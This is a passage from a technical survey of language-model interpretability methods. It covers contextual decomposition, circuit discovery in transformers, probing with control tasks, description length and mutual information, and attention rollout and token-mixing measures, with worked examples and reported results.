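Translation models also often default to the masculine. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) reports that they often choose a masculine form for a stereotypically male job even when a word like "she" calls for a feminine one. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and TowerBase chose the masculine about 85% of the time in sentences without a gender cue, while a version trained to follow instructions used feminine forms more often, about 25% of the time. These tests measure output, so they don't show whether the preference comes from bias terms, as it did in the LSTM.

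### How much depends on the rules

Contextual decomposition divides an LSTM's state between a phrase and its interactions with other words. The two parts always add up to the actual state, up to rounding, so their sum cannot show whether the division is right. Saphra and Lopez (2020), at Edinburgh, make this point in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*. Their total error was below 0.001%, but that figure does not include mistakes in dividing credit between the two parts.

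Murdoch and colleagues chose some of their rules because they gave better results, including the rule that the bias term comes first in every ordering. Under this rule, if the 0.5 in the worked example were a bias term, it would always receive 0.462 instead of 0.303, whatever the size of the other input. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect of this rule only after reviewers had read their paper, and then recalculated everything with all orderings. For "The boy greets", the accuracy of the subject without bias-term products rose from 7.7% to 69.7%. They argue that the overall pattern survived, which is true of the bias terms' own preference. But they still describe the last column of the table as a strong preference for plural verbs, which fits the old figures much better than the new ones, where the singular subject produces the right verb in most sentences.

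Another objection, raised by Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, is that the phrase's share depends on the rest of the sentence, because the formula for $\beta$ contains that sentence's $\gamma$ part. In the worked example, if the other words contributed 2.0 instead of 0.5, the phrase's share would fall from 0.602 to 0.396, even though the phrase is the same. To reduce this dependence, the researchers replace the neighbouring words with samples from a language model and average the results. On a BERT model for film reviews, this raised the correlation with human ratings of phrases from 0.31 to 0.60, and on an LSTM from 0.47 to 0.57. That correlation measures how plausible the scores are, not how faithful they are to the model. Because the score is averaged over many contexts, it also measures how much a phrase matters in general rather than how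 much it mattered in this sentence.

The Amsterdam group responds by treating the choice of interactions as a hypothesis and comparing several choices. This works when the conclusion holds across them, as the conclusion about the bias terms does. But the comparison does not replace an intervention, and nobody ran the LSTM with its bias terms changed to see whether the default disappeared.

### From phrases to interactions between words

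Saphra and Lopez turned the leftover interactions into a measurement. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the parts of the hidden state due to two words, and $h_{AB}$ is the part due to both together, the interaction is

$$\frac{\lVert h_{AB} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{AB} \rVert}$$

In an LSTM trained on English, it was generally larger for words closer together in the grammatical structure, even when the pairs compared were the same number of words apart.

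In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) moved from contextual decomposition to other methods, partly because its extensions let only adjacent groups of words interact. The methods they compared either remove words and measure how the output changes or use second derivatives. To test which were faithful, they trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets of two types until the networks made no errors. Such a network must use the link between an opening bracket and its partner, so a faithful method should give that pair a strong interaction. They scored each method by the partner's average rank, where 1 means the partner always came first and 0.5 is the result expected from random guessing.

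The result depended heavily on what replaced a removed bracket. The Shapley interaction index averages how much two symbols contribute jointly beyond what each contributes alone. It scored 0.555 when a vector of zeros replaced the removed brackets and a perfect 1.000 when brackets of the other type did. Archipelago, which groups symbols and then scores the groups, never exceeded 0.554.

The ranking changed on real sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in RoBERTa, a transformer trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Zeros were now among the best replacements, scoring 0.746 on the same index. Either the bracket test does not predict how a method performs on language, or RoBERTa relies less on these grammatical links than expected. Jumelet and Zuidema call the difficulty of carrying such guarantees over to large models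 the attribution generalisation problem, and regard it as unsolved.

### Finding circuits in transformers

Contextual decomposition itself returned as a way to find circuits. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, a mainly Berkeley team, replaced the phrase with an attention head. The $\beta$ part is the difference between the head's output on the current sentence and its average output, and $\gamma$ is the average. The method carries this split forward through the later layers, including their attention blocks:

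$$\beta_{\text{weights}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^{\top}\beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\, \beta_{\text{value}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key vector, and $\gamma$ is the rest of the real output. Starting from the model's answer, the algorithm ranks all earlier heads by the size of $\beta$ relative to $\gamma$, keeps the highest, and then discards any of these that turn out to be unnecessary. The remaining heads become the targets for the next round, and the process repeats until the circuit performs about as well as the full model.

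On three standard tasks, including the indirect object task, the scores separated the heads in manually found circuits from other heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 97%, where 50% is chance. The method took seconds, while ACDC, which automates activation patching, often took hours. Circuits built from the scores also matched the full model with fewer heads than circuits from edge attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. The manually found circuits did even better at the same size.

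Interactions are still a problem. If a head changes the value vectors in a later layer but not the queries or keys, the scores inside the softmax are zero, and the formula spreads attention evenly over all available positions, whatever the real pattern is. The difference goes to $\gamma$. It consists of content from one source directed by another, the kind of product that Jumelet and colleagues had moved into $\beta$.

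The ranking also ignores whether a head supports or opposes an answer. This is useful for finding the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit, but less useful for finding the heads that support an answer. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, therefore measure how far $\beta$ points towards the correct label and away from the others. They also take the average output from ordinary examples, with equal numbers for each label, because natural text rarely comes with matched pairs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists contextual decomposition and information-flow attribution among the methods that find circuits without such pairs.

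Nur'aini and colleagues tested their circuits by intervening on Llama-3.2-1B as it processed Indonesian reviews. The model kept 81% of its accuracy when they left the circuit's heads (about 63 of 512) intact and replaced the output of all the others with the average. It kept 43% when they instead left random heads from outside the circuit intact. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy by 53%, while removing the random heads reduced it by 14%. The team then trained only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers on four related languages. This preserved the model's Indonesian most reliably, but training heads outside the circuit sometimes worked just as well for the new languages.

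## Scoring probes by description length or mutual information

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has found grammar in the hidden states or learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) demonstrated this at Stanford in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using control tasks whose labels are random. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence, so "run" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. A probe can solve this task only by recognising the word from its vector and remembering its arbitrary tag.

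The vectors came from ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers that read in both directions. Layer 0, below them, gives each word a vector that ignores context. On layer 1, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, the larger probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

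They recommend choosing probes with high selectivity, but finding them takes some searching. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

Selectivity is harder to interpret when used to compare layers. With linear probes, accuracy is higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity is lower (26.0 against 31.4). The reversal comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy falls from 71% to 65% because words are harder to recognise from layer 2. It is doubtful that this loss of information about word identity means layer 2 encodes grammar better.

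### Sending labels in as few bits as possible

Voita and Titov proposed a measure that automatically accounts for the probe's complexity. It is based on a statistical principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarizes the principle as preferring the explanation that gives the shortest description of the data.

Suppose Alice has the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels. If both of them already had a probe that gives each correct label the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, she would need

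$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i) \ \text{bits.}$$

A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit to send, and one with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits. The total over all labels is the ordinary training loss of a classifier. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice must also communicate it, which she can do in two ways.

The variational code sends the probe's weights $\theta$ along with the labels. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that need an exact value and wide for the others. The total cost is

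$$L^{\text{var}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)}\Big]}_{\text{labels}}.$$

The KL term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from the prior, which is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. For example, if the prior for a weight is a standard normal distribution, encoding the weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A weight that stays at the prior takes no bits. Voita and Titov used a prior that also favors switching off unnecessary units during training.

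The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at labels $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, and $q_s$ is the probe trained on the first $s$ blocks, the cost is

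$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \ \sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

This invented example has 1,000 labels, each with two possible values. The labels in the random task also come to take fewer bits to encode, because words recur and the probe can memorise their labels, but this happens much later.

| Labels in the block | Labels seen before | Real task: bits per label | Real task: cost | Random task: bits per label | Random task: cost |
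|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.4 | 240 |
| Total | | | 250 | | 595 |

With more data, the probe for the random task might become just as accurate, but the total would still include the bits Alice sent before then. The total also depends on when Alice and Bob train the probe. If they trained only once, after the first 100 labels, the real task would take 550 bits. Online codes are therefore comparable only when they use the same blocks and training procedure.

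### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each cell below, the first figure is for the real tags and the second for the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
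| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Over about 950,000 words, that is roughly 0.09 bits per word for the real tags and 0.5 for the random ones. At layer 0, accuracy ranks the two sets of tags in the wrong order, since the probe does better on the random tags, while both codes are much shorter for the real ones.

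The trained probes also differ in size. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 units in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitably small probe by hand, but here training determines the size.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the ranking. The description lengths for the two layers stayed clearly separated across five seeds. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 1, the variational code for the real tags was always between 82 and 85 kilobits. For the random tags it ranged from 468 to 648 kilobits, so description length can depend considerably on the probe, but the real tags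 always had the shorter code. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten designs.

Another comparison replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. The random network still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, but it has not learned how to do so. On a larger tagging dataset, the probe reached 97.8% accuracy on layer 1 of the trained model and 95.7% on the random one, with variational codes of 209 and 273 kilobits. The trained model also had the shorter code on six other tasks, with one exception. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code at layer 2 was longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 and 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter (55 and 65 kilobits). Voita and Titov treat the two codes as estimates of the same quantity, and the codes usually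 agree, but a small difference in one of them is weak evidence.

### The argument for the best available probe

At about the same time, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave the opposite advice: use the most accurate probe you can train, however complex it is. The team, mostly at Cambridge, defined the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$:

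$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. For English parts of speech, they estimated 3.61 bits of uncertainty beforehand and 0.23 bits given BERT's vectors. Nobody can calculate the second quantity exactly, because that would require the true probabilities. A probe $q$ gives an upper bound:

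$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid R)\big)$$

The last term is the probe's error, which is never negative. A more accurate probe therefore brings the estimate closer to the true value, and a deliberately weak one makes the representation look less informative than it is. Under this definition, extracting structure from a representation is the same as learning the task.

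The next step in the argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem according to which no computation on a sentence $S$ can increase the information it carries about a label. BERT's vectors are the result of such a computation, so they cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence. They also cannot contain less if every sentence produces different vectors, because it is then possible in principle to work back from the vectors to the sentence:

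$$I(T;S) \ \ge\ I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ \ge\ I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) \ =\ I(T;S)$$

A perfect probe would therefore get the same result from BERT, a randomly initialised network and the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that by their own definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

The assumption that no two sentences share the same vectors is reasonable for BERT, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. It needs adjusting for GPT-type models, where sentences with the same beginning share their first vectors. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but the definition is weak because mutual information leaves out how useful a representation is for learning from examples, which is what researchers who probe a model want to know. For example, a text in a fixed cipher carries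 exactly as much information about its parts of speech as the original, but they are much harder to learn from it. The advice to use the best probe is right for estimating mutual information, but the theorem about BERT shows that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate.

Voita and Titov had used the same theory without reaching this conclusion. They noted that the mutual information is an upper limit on the average number of bits Alice saves by using the hidden states, but they also required a good representation to allow a simple probe.

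The Cambridge team compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which ignores context and builds one fixed vector for each word from its pieces. In theory, BERT's vectors contain all the information a fixed word vector does. But in six of eleven languages, BERT's vectors had a lower estimate of information about parts of speech, even though the team had trained 50 probes for each estimate and chosen the best. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT did better in all eleven languages when the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two words, but the gain was never more than about 12% of the label's entropy.

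The team attributed the impossible results to limited training data and concluded that researchers should formally define how easily a probe can extract information. *Bird's Eye* (2021) points out that mutual information is well known to be difficult to estimate when the vectors have many dimensions.

Their criticism of control tasks has held up better. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag for an unknown word. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, although learning a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds another objection. Its probe, which uses a trained prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The hidden states do not contain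 the random tags, so the probe has to recover the word's identity from them to look up its tag. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. The ELMo results are consistent with this. The variational code for the random tags grows from 267 kilobits at layer 0 to 612 at layer 2, as the word's identity becomes harder to recover.

### From the best probe back to the cost of probing

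Six months later, Pimentel and Cotterell made a different proposal in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that accuracy alone reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the representation, and showed that simplicity alone is no better. Under the tightest limits on a linear probe, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging was a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 to mark which word it is. This makes sense because most words nearly always have the same part of speech, and looking words up in a table of training labels gave 86% accuracy in English.

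They plotted accuracy against complexity and kept only the probes that no other probe beats on both. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it is the representation's score. They measured complexity by the size of the probe's weight matrix and, separately, by how well the same probe could memorise shuffled labels. With the first measure, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity. The team thought the task was too easy and switched to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to work out the structure of a whole sentence. With the shuffled-label measure, BERT then scored 0.57 in English, fastText 0.40 and one-hot vectors 0.32. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

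In the paper, the team objects to description length because the result depends on the prior. A different $\alpha$ changes the number of bits needed to encode the weights, so one could choose a prior that favours a particular probe. This is a fair criticism of the variational code. The online code avoids the problem, as the team acknowledges in a footnote, because its length depends only on the probabilities the probe assigns. It still involves arbitrary choices, such as the schedule and the training procedure. But Pareto probing also requires choosing a measure of complexity, which the team calls a very open problem.

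Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, conceded a good deal more. The original analysis, they write, covered only the case of unlimited data, in which there would be no reason to use a pretrained model at all. Their new measure includes the $N$ labelled examples $d_N$ from which the probe has learned:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

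The measure is the average number of bits needed to predict a new label without the representation, minus the average needed with it, after training on the same examples. The data-processing inequality does not apply to this measure, so BERT can make information more available than it was in the sentence. The measure can also be negative, for example when an untrained probe expects two independent coin flips to match with probability 2/3. Predicting the second flip takes 1 bit without seeing the first and 1.085 bits on average after seeing it, so the first flip provides −0.085 bits of information.

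This happened in the experiments too. For naming the grammatical relation between two words, BERT and similar models gave negative values when training examples were few, while fastText gave positive ones. Vectors with more dimensions made overfitting easier. Pimentel and Cotterell also withdrew the claim that probing requires harder tasks, since even part-of-speech tagging is hard enough when data are scarce.

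The new measure is close to the online code, which adds up the prediction losses along the same learning curve. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer theirs because a description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, whereas their measure settles at a fixed value. This difference matters little when comparing two representations on the same labels. Voita and Titov also report how many times shorter each code is than one that uses no model, and that ratio does not grow without limit.

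At ETH Zurich, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, came closer still. They score a representation $h$ by the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe with weights drawn at random from the prior would produce exactly the right labels $y$:

$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid h, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

Here $P$ specifies the type of probe and its prior. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over almost all possible labels. Immer and colleagues note that for a probabilistic model this is equivalent to description length, since the negative logarithm of the evidence is a number of bits, and the variational code is an upper bound on it. Their main change is to choose the best type of probe separately for each representation, so that no representation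 scores poorly because the probe doesn't suit it.

In 28 tasks, random vectors never beat pretrained ones. FastText beat multilingual BERT on tense. In Turkish, it did so on every word-level task, probably because Turkish adds many endings to words and fastText works with pieces of words. BERT was better on case in the other languages and on grammatical relations in every language. Linear probes were seldom the best choice for tasks about words or pairs of words, and even they could overfit.

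Within two years, research that began by rejecting any limit on the probe had produced a measure equivalent to description length. The measure still depends on a prior, although Immer and colleagues set the prior's strength from the data. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises a different limitation: the measure is a single number and cannot be used to test competing explanations of why one representation suits a task better than another.

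### Neighbouring words as an alternative explanation

*Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020), from Linköping, questions the assumption in most probing studies that a probe cannot work out grammar from the surrounding words because it usually receives only one word's vector at a time. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its BERT vector alone, with a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the best layers, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away.

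A part-of-speech probe could therefore recover "the" from the vector of "run" in "the run" and learn for itself that a noun often follows "the". Kunz and Kuhlmann call the idea that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words the context-only hypothesis. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis. Control tasks cannot be used to reject it, because their random tags depend only on the word itself and the neighbouring words don't help to predict them. Limiting the size of the probe or the amount of data is not enough either, because nobody has proved that a given probe is too weak to learn the task from neighbouring words.

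Description length has the same problem, because a rule about what follows "the" is simple and quick to learn, and so produces a short code. Voita and Titov's randomised ELMo is a better comparison because its vectors also contain neighbouring words. The trained model nearly always had a shorter code than the randomised one, but the reason might be that it stores those words in a form that is easier for a probe to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest saying only that representations contain features that are more or less helpful for learning a task. Description length and Bayesian evidence measure exactly that, so the objection is to what researchers conclude from the scores.

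### Recent uses and the limit of both measures

Researchers still use selectivity despite the criticism. Barez and colleagues present it as a baseline for probe accuracy in their 2026 survey, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original procedure to part-of-speech tags. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2026), by Sun, Atanasova and colleagues in Copenhagen, uses both mutual information and a description-length probe to score explanations.

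The best recent control tasks use random labels that match a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the reasoning a model writes before answering will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, with an area under the ROC curve that was higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something other than position. The real labels are also more informative than parts of speech, because they record the result of an intervention on the model.

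When the labels are ordinary linguistic ones, such as grammatical number, description length and mutual information, like probe accuracy, cannot show that a model uses the information a probe finds, because researchers calculate them from only the hidden states and the labels. If someone replaced every layer of a transformer after the eighth with layers that ignore grammatical number, both scores at layer eight would stay the same, but the model could no longer make its verbs agree with their subjects.

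## Measuring how tokens mix inside a transformer

Measures of context mixing estimate how much each token contributes to another token's vector. Unlike probes, most need no labels or training.

Above a transformer's first layer, an attention weight on a position is no longer a weight on a single word. The weights also become less informative in higher layers, as Abnar and Zuidema showed in a small transformer that they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The model had six layers of eight heads, reached 96% accuracy and based its answer on the final vector of a special classification token. Above the third layer, that token spread its attention almost evenly over the sentence instead of focusing on the subject, even where changing the subject between singular and plural flipped the model's answer.

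### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema therefore traced the weights back to the input. They averaged the heads in each layer and drew the model as a graph, with a node for each token at each layer and an edge for each attention weight. To represent the residual connection, which carries each token's old vector forward, they added the identity matrix $I$ to the attention matrix $W$, then halved the result so that each row still sums to 1:

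$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across layers to get $\tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$. This is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from a final vector to an input token, then adding up the products.

Take the two-token text "Boys run" and a model with two layers. "Boys" attends only to itself. "Run" attends to "Boys" with weight 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, and to itself with the rest. The matrices are

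$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Information from "Boys" can reach the final vector of "run" in two ways. It can move to the position of "run" in layer 2, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or move there in layer 1 and stay, which contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Rollout adds these contributions, which gives "Boys" a score of 0.37 and "run" the remaining 0.63. The raw attention weight in the last layer would give "Boys" a score of 0.2.

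Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between a final vector and an input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity. In the example, the two paths to "Boys" carry 0.1 and 0.3 and have no pipe in common, so the flow is 0.4. The flow to "run" is 0.7. The scores add up to more than 1 because each is a separate maximum.

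Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of rollout as $O(d\,n^2)$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, and that of flow as $O(d^2 n^4)$. Doubling the text length multiplies the first by four and the second by sixteen. The rollout figure applies to tracing a single final vector, but multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes about $d\,n^3$ steps.

They tested the scores by replacing each input token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed, a procedure they call blank-out. They also computed gradients. The table shows average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

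| Comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out, layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Blank-out, layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Blank-out, layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, layer 6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow clearly beat raw attention in the upper layers, but they do worse in layer 1. The residual term must be responsible, since it is their only difference from raw attention in that layer. The term adds 0.5 to the classification token's weight on itself, which moves that token to the top of the ranking and leaves the others in the same order.

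The results were much weaker on a pretrained model. When DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, classified film reviews, no method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14. In GPT-type models, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones, so both measures are biased towards the start of the text unless researchers correct for this.

### What attention weights leave out

In long texts, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved this at ETH Zurich. They write a head's output as $AT$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and each row of $T$ is the vector that one position supplies for copying. The rank of $T$ cannot exceed the head's dimension, which is 64 in BERT. If the text has more tokens than that, some rows of $T$ are combinations of others, and there is a matrix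 $\tilde{A}$, not zero, for which

$$\tilde{A}\,T = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (A + \tilde{A})\,T = A\,T$$

The new weights also have to be positive and sum to 1. Requiring them to sum to 1 removes one more dimension from the possible choices of $\tilde{A}$, and a small enough $\tilde{A}$ keeps the weights positive because softmax never produces an exact zero. Suppose three tokens supply the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Someone reading the weights would call the middle token the most important in the first case and the least important in the second.

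Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this "effective attention" differed more from raw attention in longer texts, and a well-known peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared. Effective weights can be negative, however, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that yields proper probabilities. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how the model generates its weights from queries and keys, and finds that identifiability also depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Since the model does compute one particular set of weights, the proof is a problem only for those who treat a weight as the size of an effect.

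The Zurich team also measured how much of each word remains in its own position. A linear map could identify 93% of the input tokens from BERT's last layer. But measured with gradients, the median token's contribution to its own vector was only 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original token in 30% of cases. Abnar and Zuidema cite this study when they motivate their methods by saying that tokens are no longer identifiable in the higher layers. The mixing figures support them better than the identification figures do, since a vector can be mostly context and still reveal its original word.

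Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. A Japanese team led by Goro Kobayashi tested this with norm-based analysis, which they had introduced in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Instead of the attention weight, this method measures the length of the vector that attention actually transfers. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended it to the whole attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalisation. Apart from a constant, the block's output at position $i$ is exactly a sum of vectors $F_i(x_j)$, one for each input token. The share that comes from context is

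$$r_i = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} F_i(x_j) \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} F_i(x_j) \big\rVert + \big\lVert F_i(x_i) \big\rVert}$$

On Wikipedia text, this share averaged 18.8% in BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa, while rollout's formula implies 48.6% and 47.9%. The measured shares are lower mainly because the residual connection carries much longer vectors than attention produces. Lowering attention's share from 0.5 to 0.2 in the "Boys run" example would reduce rollout's score for "Boys" from 0.37 to 0.16.

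Small amounts of mixing add up across layers. A token that keeps 81% of its vector at each of 12 layers ends up with about 8% of the original, ignoring anything that returns from other positions. This is close to the 10.7% from Zurich, although one study measured lengths and the other gradients. If each layer kept only 51%, as rollout assumes, about 0.03% would remain. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) therefore measures the residual connection's share in each layer of recent models such as Qwen3, and compares the resulting rollout with rollouts that use the fixed half or attention alone.

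### Rollout in deep networks

Multiplying many such matrices makes their rows more and more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, studied this in transformers with 3 to 20 layers that predict a person's age from blood measurements. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures the largest difference between any two rows of a rollout matrix $R$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

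$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \lvert R_{ij} - R_{kj} \rvert$$

The rows in the "Boys run" example are (1, 0) and (0.37, 0.63), so the coefficient is 0.63. In the age models, the coefficient fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed. Rollout in the deepest model therefore gives almost the same scores for every final vector. The scores still vary between input variables, and vary more in trained models than in random ones, but they can no longer show that two tokens draw on different sources.

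Rollout leaves out the value vectors, normalisation and the feed-forward blocks, so the tokens' actual vectors may not have become equally alike. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat rollout as a diagnostic of attention, not an explanation of the model's predictions.

They also derive an upper limit on the coefficient for each layer, $\kappa\big(\tfrac12(I + A)\big) \le \tfrac12\big(1 + \kappa(A)\big)$, where $A$ is now the raw attention matrix. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) shows that the two sides are equal exactly when, in at least one of the pairs of tokens whose attention differs most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. With special tokens excluded, this was true of essentially every input at every layer in RoBERTa and DistilBERT, so the limit for a single layer was as tight as possible.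 But the coefficient for a whole network is usually much smaller than the product of the coefficients for its layers, so the overall mixing can't be calculated from the layer coefficients alone.

*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) reports a related effect in a model that estimates a person's pulse from video. The model is designed to block many attention connections in each layer. After six layers, rollout gave every blocked connection a positive score, and together these made up about 48% of the total weight between different positions. Some of these scores may reflect real information flow, since information can pass through a third position, but a rollout map does not show which connections were open.

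### ALTI: closeness to the sum

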